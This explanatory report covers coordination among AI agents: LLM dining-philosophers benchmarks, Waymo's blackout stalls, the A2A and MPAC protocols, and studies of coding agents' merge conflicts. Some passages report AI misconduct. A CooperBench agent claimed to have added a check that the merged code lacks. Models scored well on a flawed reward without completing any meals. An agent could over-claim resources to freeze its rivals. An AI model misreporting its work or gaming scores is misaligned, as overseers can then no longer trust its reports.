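European rules for shared drone airspace handle requests of equal priority in order of arrival. This favors operators who can plan ahead. A company that schedules a survey the night before gets its airspace, while a courier whose order arrives ten minutes before takeoff has to fly around it. An operator also loses nothing by reserving a much larger block than it needs, unless the rules limit the size.

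### Language models at the philosophers' table

In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested whether agents built on large language models could avoid deadlock. They seated five copies of the same model at the table. On each turn, the copies simultaneously chose whether to take the left fork, take the right fork, release their forks or wait. If two reached for the same fork, the lower-numbered philosopher got it. A philosopher with both forks automatically ate and released them. Episodes lasted up to 30 turns. The standard instructions described deadlock and told the agents to avoid it, but did not explain how.

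| Agent | Deadlocked episodes | Rate | 95% interval | Meals per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4 of 30 | 13.3% | 5–30% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 of 20 | 25.0% | 11–47% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 20 | 55.0% | 34–74% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 14 of 20 | 70.0% | 48–86% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 23 of 30 | 76.7% | 59–88% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 of 30 | 90.0% | 74–97% | 0.15 |

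No model deadlocked less often than agents that chose at random, although GPT-5.2's rate was too close to theirs to distinguish. Copies of the same model tend to reason their way to the same move, while random agents often choose different ones. But GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok produced more meals per turn than the random agents, so deadlock rate alone is a poor way to rank agents.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed the conditions for Gemini, which had the most room to improve. A fairness score of 1 means that everyone ate equally often.

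| Change | Deadlocked episodes | Meals per turn | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 of 30 | 0.15 | 0.83 |
| One round of messages before each move | 26 of 30 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Three rounds | 0 of 20 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Five rounds | 1 of 20 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Instruction to predict the neighbors' moves | 1 of 20 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Instruction to wait at random | 0 of 20 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Fixed claiming order | 0 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
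| Memory of the last five turns | 18 of 20 | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| No stated goal | 20 of 20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten philosophers | 3 of 30 | 1.11 | 0.66 |

One round of messages left the deadlock rate at 86.7 percent, probably because the announced plans clashed and the agents had no time to revise them. For Llama, deadlocks rose from 23 to 28 of 30 episodes with one round. With three rounds, Gemini's agents could see a clash and resolve it before moving, but this took four to five times as many calls to the model.

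In the three-round test, agents did what they had announced 76.2 percent of the time. If the lapses were independent, all five agents would have done so in only about a quarter of turns, yet no episode deadlocked. Dining philosophers can tolerate these lapses because they can put a fork down on the next turn, but a van that enters a crossing after announcing that it would wait may crash before it can correct the mistake.

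Under the claiming order, even-numbered philosophers reached right first and odd-numbered ones reached left first. The order required no extra calls and produced the most meals of any five-philosopher test, but distributed them least equally. A likely cause of the inequality is that the environment always breaks ties in favor of the lower-numbered philosopher. Two pairs of neighbors reach first for the same fork, so if everyone follows the order exactly, the higher-numbered philosopher in each pair never eats.

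Random waiting also ended the deadlocks, but the philosophers ate fewer than half as many meals. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the lower count to a rule that reduces philosopher 0's meals. However, their published instructions contain no such rule and tell every philosopher to wait sometimes, so the waiting itself is a simpler explanation.

Making the agents move one at a time eliminated deadlock for GPT-5.2, Gemini and Llama. Claude still failed in 12 of 20 episodes and Grok in 5 of 20. Claude's agents spent about 36 percent of their moves waiting, compared with 11 percent for Gemini's. Most of Claude's failures were standoffs that lasted until time ran out.

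The remedies look strong, but the evidence for them comes from a single model. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is also compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 percent. More importantly, all the agents at a table received the same instructions. Agents from rival firms would not, unless a standard gave every firm the same claiming order.

### A high score with no meals

In June 2026, Hasan and BusiReddyGari reported tests of newer models in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*. With five philosophers and 30 episodes per model, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10 percent of episodes, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30 percent, and GPT-5.4 in 53 percent. Unlike in the first experiment, the philosophers moved one at a time in a shuffled order, had only five turns each, and had to choose to eat once they held both forks. The rates therefore can't show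 whether newer models would do better when everyone moves at once.

The follow-up's main finding concerns how to measure success. Each episode received the score

score = 1.0 × (no deadlock) + 0.5 × throughput − 0.3 × variance − 0.1 × idling,

where "no deadlock" is 1 or 0, throughput is the number of meals per philosopher per round, variance measures how unequally they ate, and idling is the share of moves spent waiting. Mistral-Small 24B averaged 0.827, close to Grok's 0.848 and well above GPT-5.4's 0.454. Its philosophers did not eat a single meal. They avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes, and that was worth almost the whole score.

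The formula penalizes the first few meals. If one of five philosophers eats once in five rounds, throughput rises by 1/25, which adds 0.02 to the score, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.16, which subtracts 0.048. If no one eats twice, the score is higher than it would be with no meals only after a fourth philosopher has eaten. For all four commercial models, the average penalty for unequal meals was larger than the average bonus for eating.

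Another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, earned a perfect score because the test software could not read any of its commands, so nothing happened. Hasan and BusiReddyGari also trained Qwen3-14B on this score. After training, the model produced fewer meals and deadlocked in 27 of 30 episodes, up from 26, but one short training run is too little evidence to conclude that the score caused these changes.

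Tests of a signaling standard should count completed tasks and delays as well as deadlocks. Counting only deadlocks would be like judging a city's traffic only by its collisions, which would miss a car that stops in a junction and stays there.

### Robotaxis at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had programmed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But a car could ask a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to go, and it then waited for an answer.

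Waymo (2026) gave state regulators a timeline, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added the city's records.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights fail. Waymo sees no notable problems for several hours. |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it. |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own depots have lost power. |
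| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and replies slow down. |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out. A disabled Waymo car blocks its way, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 p.m. | The city tells robotaxi companies to avoid the area of a fire. A Waymo car blocks a fire crew on its way there. |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service. |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

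Waymo at first declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It later disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and had made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without help. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and Waymo did not say how many happened at dark traffic lights.

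The city identified 42 incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. Stalled Waymo cars blocked public transit in seven of the 42, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA believes these records undercount the incidents because staff had more urgent work than reporting them.

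The cars were competing for a limited number of remote employees, not waiting for one another as the philosophers do. Suppose the employees can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach the front. Stopping to request help under uncertainty is a sensible precaution for one car, but it failed here because hundreds of cars with the same software did so at the same time.

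Tesla (2026) told the regulators that its cars completed every ride that day, but those cars had human drivers, who could apply the four-way-stop rule without asking anyone. A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars had trouble, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. The reports after 6 p.m. show that suspending service did not clear the streets at once.

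Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out. In *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, Wang (2026) reports on a March 2026 city hearing where officials said people had to move more than 60 of the cars by hand. A Waymo manager explained there that cars told of a regional outage no longer need to ask for help at dark traffic lights. This change removes the queue of requests rather than adding staff to handle it.

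California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and report immobilized cars. Local emergency officials can declare an area closed, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes, which is a form of prescriptive cooperation. Some provisions took effect immediately in April 2026, and others were to follow over several months.

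San Francisco had asked for more, including mandatory emergency plans that companies would test with city agencies. The state's utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, has moved more slowly. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal from September, covers matters such as exemptions, permits and airports, but not disaster planning. In August, the commission's staff had approved Waymo's expansion into more of California after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit operator had objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco outage. Staff ruled that the objection was outside the scope of their review because the DMV oversees safety on the road (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

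The cars have continued to block streets for other reasons. Trock (2026) reported in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that idling Waymo cars ran out of charge during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and obstructed traffic for hours. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November. One reason was that some had failed to stay stopped when police signaled by hand. That fault matters more now that the cars cross dark junctions without asking, because police often direct traffic by hand when the lights fail, as they did in San Francisco.

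## What agent-to-agent protocols announce

The language models at the philosophers' table took part in one program, which told them who their neighbors were and what moves they could make. Software agents from different firms have no such program, so a retailer's agent that needs a parcel delivered must find a courier's agent, learn what it can do, and send a request in a form it can process.

### Messages labeled by purpose

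The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), which came out of American defense research in the early 1990s, labeled each message with its purpose. An agent used "ask-if" to pose a question, "tell" to state a fact and "achieve" to ask another agent to bring something about.

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which companies and universities set up in 1996, wrote a stricter successor called FIPA-ACL. It has 22 message types, including "request", "propose" and "refuse", so an agent can identify a refusal from the message type alone. FIPA also standardized whole conversations, such as one in which an agent calls for proposals, others propose or refuse, and the first agent accepts one offer and rejects the rest.

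FIPA defined these labels by the sender's state of mind. An agent may send "inform" only if it believes the statement and intends the receiver to believe it too. The computer scientist Munindar Singh objected in 1998 that outsiders can't inspect a program's beliefs, so nobody could test whether an agent complied. Developers also needed a shared vocabulary for message content, which the labels did not supply. FIPA became a committee of the engineering association IEEE in 2005, and its language was little used outside research and a few industrial systems.

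*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) traces IBM's Agent Communication Protocol to FIPA-ACL and lists "propose", "accept", "reject" and "counter" among its message types. IBM's protocol merged into A2A (Agent2Agent) in August 2025 (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*). A2A messages label the sender's role as "user" or "agent" but don't label the message's purpose, so the receiver has to work out from the content whether a message is a question, an offer or an order.

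### An A2A exchange step by step

Google announced A2A in April 2025, and the project released version 1.0 on 12 March 2026. A2A standardizes how one agent delegates work to another, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, connects agents to tools and data.

Suppose the retailer's agent wants the courier's agent to deliver a parcel:

1. The retailer's agent downloads the courier's agent card. By default, this is a file named agent-card.json in a folder called ".well-known" on the courier's web domain. Agents can also get cards from a registry, but A2A does not define a standard one.
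2. The card lists the agent's name, provider and skills, with example requests and accepted formats. It also lists the ways to log in and the addresses that accept messages, in order of preference. The retailer's agent uses the first address whose message format it supports.
3. The retailer's agent logs in and sends a message, which can contain text, files and structured data.
4. The courier's agent either answers directly or opens a task with its own identifier.
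5. The retailer's agent follows the task by asking for its state, keeping a connection open for updates, or giving a web address for notifications.
6. The courier's agent returns its results as "artifacts", such as a shipping label.

The courier writes its own card, so the card could be forged. The courier can sign the card, but a signature shows only who published it, not whether the courier has the listed skills.

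Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, lists eight states for a task:

| State | Example |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The courier's agent has received the job but not started it. |
| Working | It is arranging the delivery. |
| Input required | It needs the recipient's address. |
| Authorization required | It needs access to the retailer's account. |
| Completed | It has booked the delivery. |
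| Failed | Its booking system broke down. |
| Canceled | The retailer's agent called off the job. |
| Rejected | The courier does not serve that town. |

The two "required" states pause a task until the client (here, the retailer's agent) supplies what is missing. The last four are final, so a client must start a new task to try again. An agent that rejects a job can attach an explanation, but A2A has no standard list of reasons, so the retailer's agent has to read the text to learn whether the courier is full until noon or never delivers to that town.

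### What A2A leaves out

A2A covers only part of what the four classes of cooperation describe:

| Class | Closest equivalent in A2A |
|---|---|
| Status sharing | The remote agent reports the progress of a task to its client. |
| Intent sharing | No standard message. An agent can describe its plans in text. |
| Agreement seeking | A client asks an agent to take on a task, and the agent accepts, asks for more information or rejects it. |
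| Prescriptive cooperation | None. A client can request cancellation, but the remote agent may be unable to cancel. |

The agent card fits none of these classes because it describes an agent's standing abilities, not its current or planned actions. Agreement seeking is the closest, but a driver who asks for a gap wants the other vehicle to change its plans, while an A2A client usually wants another agent to do a job.

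The protocol has no standard way for an agent to announce a planned action to bystanders, yield to another agent, or resolve contention. Of the eleven operations in version 1.0, six send, follow, list or cancel tasks, four manage notifications, and one fetches a more detailed agent card. A client uses all of them to communicate with a remote agent it has chosen.

Agent-to-agent protocols deliberately leave some information out. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, which means agents can work together without sharing their plans, reasoning or tools. When a client asks for a list of tasks, the remote agent must return only those the client has permission to see. These rules protect business secrets and let each firm change its software freely, but they also hide possible conflicts between agents.

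Suppose two firms share a source file, and each uses a different coding agent to change it. Each firm sees the status "working" for its own task but can't see the other firm's task, and the agents may never detect each other. Both tasks can end as "completed" even if the second agent has overwritten the first one's changes.

Vehicles avoid some of this trouble because a broadcast reaches every vehicle in radio range, and those are roughly the ones that might collide. Software agents can affect the same file from opposite sides of the world, so a sender can't rely on proximity to reach the agents it might conflict with. Agents need a common place to announce their plans, such as the system that stores the file. A separate proposal called MPAC has agents declare their work before they start it.

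Conflicts over a resource are easier to settle when one agent controls it. If two retailers want the courier's last van, the courier's agent can accept one job and reject the other, or hold both as "submitted" while it decides. A2A has no standard field for a job's urgency or its place in a queue, so each courier can choose between jobs differently, which is inconvenient but doesn't double-book the van.

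Delegation can also create a deadlock. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can pass parts of a task to other agents, and that the user may know only the first one. Suppose the courier's agent asks a customs agent for clearance, the customs agent asks a records agent for the parcel's history, and the records agent asks the courier's agent. If each handles only one task at a time, none can proceed. The first two tasks can show "working" indefinitely, because that state does not distinguish a busy agent from one waiting for another.

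A2A allows extensions, which can add new data, operations and task states. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a field in which an agent lists the extensions it supports, so agents could use it to advertise a right-of-way rule. Kang and Diponegoro name four official example extensions (Secure Passport, Timestamp, Traceability and Agent Gateway Protocol), none of which sets a right of way. Traceability attaches identifiers that follow a request from agent to agent. These could help the courier's agent recognize its own request coming back, but only if every agent in the chain passes them on.

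### A new layer or plain language

Some researchers want another layer of standards above A2A. Kang and Diponegoro checked five agent protocols for six features of group decision-making: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of dissent, referral to a human, and an audit trail. No protocol fully supported any of them, and A2A had only partial support for membership. In their example, five agents must decide whether a system's design meets legal requirements. A2A could carry the agents' votes as ordinary message content, but it has no rules for counting them.

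Kang and Diponegoro conclude that a whole layer is missing, but they weaken this conclusion by saying that A2A extensions could in theory supply all six features and that nobody has written them. They also treat resource allocation as a result of group decisions and leave it out of the comparison. Their results are therefore of little use for understanding contention, and a vote would usually be a slow way to decide which agent edits a file first.

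Charles Fleming and colleagues at Cisco proposed a different addition in November 2025. One new layer would standardize the form of messages, including labels such as "request" and "inform", much as KQML did. A second would let agents agree on the meaning of their terms before starting work. The retailer's agent might take "delivered" to mean that the recipient has signed for the parcel, while the courier's agent takes it to mean that the parcel is on the doorstep. The two would first agree on a formal definition and use it throughout the exchange.

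Others argue that agents built on language models can settle such matters in conversation. In 2024, Samuele Marro and colleagues at the University of Oxford demonstrated this with a system called Agora. Its agents begin in plain language. If they keep having the same kind of exchange, they write down a format for it and use ordinary code to handle later messages. In a demonstration with 100 agents, this cost about a fifth as much as using plain language throughout. The agents still ended up with fixed formats for routine work, but they wrote the formats themselves rather than relying on a standards committee.

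In the dining-philosophers tests, communication ended Gemini's deadlocks only when the agents could exchange several rounds of messages. Agents that share files usually have time for that. But the agents in the tests knew who their neighbors were, and agents that don't know about each other can't start a conversation.

The history of the internet shows that an elaborate new layer can lose to simpler protocols already in use. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes how international standards bodies spent years in the 1980s designing a complete set of network protocols called OSI. Governments and large vendors backed it, but its complexity made it hard to build products that worked together. The simpler TCP/IP protocols, which engineers had tested in working software as they wrote them, already had many users and won. By the early 1990s, many OSI committees were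 coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP.

Waiting also has a drawback. Bucknall and colleagues argue that security is hard to add to a protocol already in wide use, partly because a firm that adopts a safer version gains little until others do too. A give-way rule is hard to add later for the same reason. A practical compromise would be to leave most matters to plain language and standardize only a small rule for who yields when talks fail, much as vehicles under ETSI's scheme fall back on the traffic rules.

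### Who uses A2A

Several groups are competing to set standards for agents. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) calls the contest a "land grab" that covers communication, tools, payments and identity. Edwards runs two companies in the field, Authrty and cheqd.

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025. On 17 August 2026, the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that also oversees MCP. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) noted that this move could make it easier to combine agents and tools from different providers. As of November, A2A's stable release was version 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate.

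The A2A Protocol project's announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), presents the move as protection against control by a single vendor. Bucknall and colleagues are less confident in how agent protocols in general are governed. They focus on MCP and find that a few people and companies hold most of the decision-making power. The same concern would apply to a right-of-way rule for agents, because whoever writes the rule decides whose agents have to wait.

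Support for A2A looks broad. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that more than 150 organizations supported the protocol and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their cloud platforms. The August announcement still gave the figure as "over 150". Supporting a standard is easier than using it, however, and Rijo's article reports that only 5 of 22 AI firms use A2A.

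That figure matches one from an audit by Kochar and colleagues, who studied privacy controls in AI products in October 2026 and also recorded which protocols each company used. The audit covered the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies in a Forbes ranking, and two chatbot makers missing from those lists, xAI and DeepSeek.

| Protocol | Used in the company's own products | Including partner platforms and third-party packages |
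|---|---|---|
| MCP | 16 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| A2A | 5 of 22 | 12 of 22 |

The higher A2A figure is uncertain, because the evidence for three of the 12 companies (Apple, Meta and Databricks) is minimal. The lower one may understate A2A's share among firms that sell agents, because four of the 22 companies didn't offer the public an agent or a platform for building one. If none of the five users is among those four, the share rises from 23 to 28 percent. Kochar and colleagues selected companies by size, value and chatbot traffic, while the project's list of adopters includes business-software firms such as ServiceNow and SAP. The audit therefore doesn't measure how common A2A is across the software industry. In the audit, A2A was the only agent-to-agent protocol that more than one of the 22 companies used.

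Publishing a card does not guarantee that other agents can use it. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page from the software interface directory APIs.io, counts 421 providers in the directory's network that publish an agent card in the standard place. Only 258 of those cards, or 61 percent, conform to version 1.0.0. A client that strictly follows that version may be unable to read the others.

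## Declaring work before doing it in shared code

A repository stores a software project's files and their history. Coding agents usually copy it, change their copy and then merge the changes back. Git, the most common tool for this, combines two sets of changes automatically unless they clash, for example because both alter the same lines or one deletes a file that the other edits. If they clash, Git reports a merge conflict, which a person or an agent has to resolve. Two agents can therefore work on the same file for hours and discover the overlap only when they merge.

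Overlapping work is common. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a change) written by agents. Of these, 79.4 percent were open at the same time as another agent-written request in the same repository. When Xu and colleagues test-merged a sample of overlapping pairs, 19.8 percent of pairs from the same agent product conflicted, compared with 41.7 percent of pairs from different products.

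That gap may reflect the repositories more than the agents. Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), in *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, looked at 60 repositories that had both a same-product pair and a different-product pair. The same-product pair conflicted in 17 repositories and the different-product pair in 26, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

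### Two agents with one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can avoid such clashes by talking. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents are each assigned one new feature to add to the same real open-source project. The features are compatible, but in 77.3 percent of tasks even the reference solutions conflict when merged. Each agent sees only its own feature, works on its own copy of the code, and can message the other at any time. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features.

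When two agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 split two features between them, they succeeded on about 25 percent of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both. The agents spent up to 20 percent of their steps on messages, which reduced merge conflicts for most models but didn't significantly improve success for any. Messages helped agents agree on where each would edit, but not on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided up the lines correctly but still failed because they had never discussed the parameter values their code would use.

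Early and specific messages were associated with fewer conflicts. Pairs of agents that sent a plan in their first turn had merge conflicts 29.4 percent of the time, compared with 51.5 percent for the rest. Agents also mentioned line numbers more often in conflict-free runs, 32.6 times on average compared with 22.5 in the others. This is only a correlation, and agents that plan early may be better at the work in other ways. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) instructs each agent to send its plan and the interfaces it will define (the names and inputs through which other code uses its functions), and to read the other agent's, before writing code.

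Khatua and colleagues also reviewed 50 failed runs by hand to find the causes:

- In 42 percent, one agent had explained its work and the other carried on as if that work would not exist.
- In 32 percent, an agent did not do what it had promised.
- In 26 percent, communication broke down, for example because an agent never answered a question.

One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported that it had, but the merged code had no such check. Its partner could not verify this because the two worked on separate copies. The agents shared a goal and had nothing to gain from misleading each other, so their announcements were credible in Farrell and Rabin's sense, but even a credible announcement is unreliable if the sender fails to carry it out.

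On 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. If each extra agent brought its own feature, having more features to get right would explain only part of the drop, because at the two-agent rate four independent features would all work 0.686² = 47 percent of the time.

### Newer models and shared notes

CooperBench (2026) reran its benchmark tasks in May with GPT-5.5. It compared a single agent with two peers that could exchange code through Git, and with a team in which a lead agent merged a member's work into its own. The team also shared a task list and a page for notes.

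*Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 183 of the 652 task pairs had faulty or ambiguous requirements. In one, the instructions called a parameter "compress" while the hidden test used "compression". The table gives GPT-5.5's success rates with and without those pairs.

| Arrangement | All 652 pairs | 469 pairs left after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Two peers | 50.5% | 59.1% |
| One agent | 55.5% | 66.3% |
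| Lead and member | 61.8% | 74.4% |

Peers still did worse than one agent, but they trailed by 5 to 7 percentage points instead of succeeding half as often. Besides the change of model, the peers now had shared Git access and ran in different agent software. The software affected the gap, which was 4 points in one program and 14 in another with the same model on a sample of about 50 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 still showed the old pattern, with one agent succeeding on 26 of 47 pairs and two peers on only 13.

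Many of GPT-5.5's peer failures came from too much synchronization. In 32 percent of pairs, the two agents submitted identical code. CooperBench attributes this to the agents pulling in each other's work until both had the solution for one feature and had lost the other feature.

The team did much better with a shared task list and notes page. With its full setup, it succeeded on 31 of 50 tasks, compared with 20 of 48 without the task list and 15 of 46 without the notes page. Removing the formal coordination protocol did not reduce success, as the team still completed 35 of 50 tasks. A common place to look up who is doing what seems to have helped more than prescribed steps for reporting it.

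Splitting the work saved little time. The median task took two peers 3 minutes 26 seconds and one agent 3 minutes 50 seconds, though the single agent ran on busier machines. The team of a lead and a member took 4 minutes 23 seconds because the lead spent about half that time merging and retesting after the member had finished. For tasks this small, using one agent is often the best way to avoid contention, but that isn't an option when the agents work for different principals.

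Relic, a system by Du and colleagues, lets agents turn repeated problems into rules, such as a required review before anyone changes an interface. Software then enforces these rules. In one experiment, new agents passed 25.4 percent of test cases without any rules and 34.6 percent when they received the rules as text. When software also enforced the rules, they passed 41.2 percent. The gain from enforcement is uncertain (95 percent interval: 0.7 to 15.6 points), but it fits with the broken promises in CooperBench.

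Relic's reported success rate of 79.1 percent on the 469 pairs is harder to interpret. Relic used Claude Opus 4.6, while the other arrangements used GPT-5.5. The audit ran alongside Relic's own tests, and of the 183 pairs the audit removed, Relic had failed 123 and passed 21. Before any exclusions, Relic's success rate was 63.0 percent and the lead-and-member team's was 63.5 percent.

### How MPAC handles an overlap

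In these tests, one experimenter controlled both agents. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol for agents with different principals. It works through a coordinator, a program that receives every message and puts them in a single order:

1. Each agent joins a session and identifies itself.
2. Before working, an agent announces its intent. The announcement states an objective, a scope (the files or other resources it will touch), a priority and an expiry time.
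3. The coordinator compares the scopes. If two overlap, it sends a conflict report that names the agents involved, the type of conflict and its severity.
4. Each agent replies that it has seen the report, accepts it or disputes it, and can give reasons.
5. If the agents do not settle the matter, one of them can escalate it to an arbiter, who may be a person.
6. If nobody resolves the conflict before a deadline, the coordinator freezes the disputed scope and rejects any change to it.
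7. An agent that submits a change includes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file contents, from before and after its work. If the "before" hash no longer matches the shared files, the coordinator rejects the change as stale.

Announcing a scope is intent sharing, exchanging positions is agreement seeking, and an arbiter's ruling is prescriptive cooperation. If an agent crashes, the coordinator suspends its intent, and another agent can ask to take over the work.

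Qian and colleagues demonstrated the protocol with two Claude agents working for engineers called Alice and Bob. Alice's agent planned to fix a bug that affected when login tokens expire. Bob's planned to remove duplicated login code. The coordinator compared their scopes:

{auth.py, auth_middleware.py} ∩ {auth.py, auth_middleware.py, models.py} = {auth.py, auth_middleware.py}.

The coordinator reported a conflict of medium severity over the two shared files. Alice's agent argued that fixing a security flaw should come first, and Bob's agent agreed that its cleanup could wait. Alice's agent submitted its fix. Bob's agent then submitted changes based on the original files, and the coordinator rejected them because the hashes were out of date. Bob's agent fetched the new files, redid its work and succeeded.

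The hash check alone would have prevented the silent overwriting that A2A allows. The announcement was also meant to save effort, but Bob's agent did the cleanup twice even though it had agreed to go second. The agent could have avoided repeating the work only by waiting for Alice's change before starting.

The agreement also came easily because both agents ran the same model and Bob's agent had no reason to insist. Rival firms could exaggerate their urgency, as the delivery vans did. MPAC doesn't specify who goes first in that case and leaves the decision to the agents, an arbiter or a policy they agree on beforehand. Without a decision, the freeze stops both sides, which protects the files but is close to a deadlock. A default such as "the earlier announcement goes first" would let at least one agent continue.

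In MPAC's stricter mode, agents must announce their intent, and they may also have to wait for the coordinator's permission before changing anything. In the basic mode, announcing is recommended but not required, and agents can change the files first and report afterward.

### What MPAC's benchmark measures

Qian and colleagues timed three agents reviewing a change that affected three connected parts of a program. In the baseline, meant to represent coordination through people, the agents took turns and fixed conflicts afterward. With MPAC, they worked at the same time.

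| Seconds | In turn | With MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total elapsed time | 131.76 | 27.38 |
| Model's thinking time, all agents added together | 63.11 | 57.13 |
| Waiting, exchanges and rework, all agents added together | 68.65 | 3.02 |

The reported speedup of 4.8 times combines the effect of the protocol with the effect of working in parallel. If the three agents had started together without a protocol and split the baseline's thinking time equally, they would have finished thinking in about 21 seconds. They might then have needed time to repair conflicts, but Qian and colleagues did not test this arrangement, so the benchmark can't show whether MPAC would have been faster. They also ran each tested arrangement only once, and they call the result an existence demonstration and plan a larger study.

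Another limit of MPAC is that all agents depend on one coordinator. If it fails, they must stop making changes until it recovers. The protocol also assumes that the coordinator may crash but will not cheat, so agents have to trust it, and rival firms would have to agree on who runs it.

MPAC has three security profiles. The open profile requires no credentials and suits testing within a team. The authenticated profile requires a credential, such as a key or a certificate, and rejects repeated or outdated messages. The verified profile also requires that the coordinator can check each credential with its issuer, and prevents agents from appointing themselves arbiter.

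These profiles control who can take part, but not whether participants announce their work honestly. An agent with valid credentials could announce a far larger scope than it needs and dispute every overlap, which would freeze its rivals' files until an arbiter intervened. Qian and colleagues leave a full analysis of dishonest participants to future work.

### Whether a list of files is enough

MPAC's coordinator finds overlaps by comparing lists of declared resources, which for code usually means files. Subramanian and colleagues tested how well file lists match real conflicts in MergeGym, their benchmark of agent pull requests. Of 167 pairs of pull requests that conflicted when merged, 79 (47.3 percent) had no changed files in common, so a coordinator that compared only the changed files would have missed them.

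The cause was mostly that the agents had copied the repository at different times. Suppose Alice's agent copies the repository on Monday and edits auth.py. On Tuesday a colleague merges another change to the same lines. On Wednesday Bob's agent copies the updated repository and edits only models.py. Git merges the two agents' versions by comparing both with Monday's, the last version they have in common. Bob's copy contains the colleague's edit, so Git reports a conflict in auth.py, a file that Bob's agent never touched.

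Subramanian and colleagues checked this explanation by reapplying both agents' changes to a common starting version. They could do this for 48 of the 79 pairs, and all 48 then merged cleanly. The 47.3 percent figure therefore shows that a declaration should also identify the version the agent started from, not that file lists miss half of the clashes between two agents' own edits. *Claim Plane* (2026) ties each declared intent to an exact version of the repository.

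File lists can also raise false alarms. Among 577,045 pairs of pull requests open at the same time, 7.38 percent changed at least one file in common, but a third of those shared only files such as documentation and configuration. File lists can also miss duplicate work, because two agents may do the same job in different files. Of 6,945 pairs with nearly identical titles, 79.6 percent had no file in common. Comparing objectives as well as scopes might catch this duplication.

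An agent also has to know what it will change before it starts. Subramanian and colleagues had a language model predict from titles, descriptions and other early information whether two pull requests would change the same file. The best method ranked a pair that overlapped above one that didn't 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An agent that has already studied the code should be able to predict its own changes better, but it will sometimes need to widen its scope midway. MPAC therefore lets agents update an intent, and the coordinator then checks for overlaps again.

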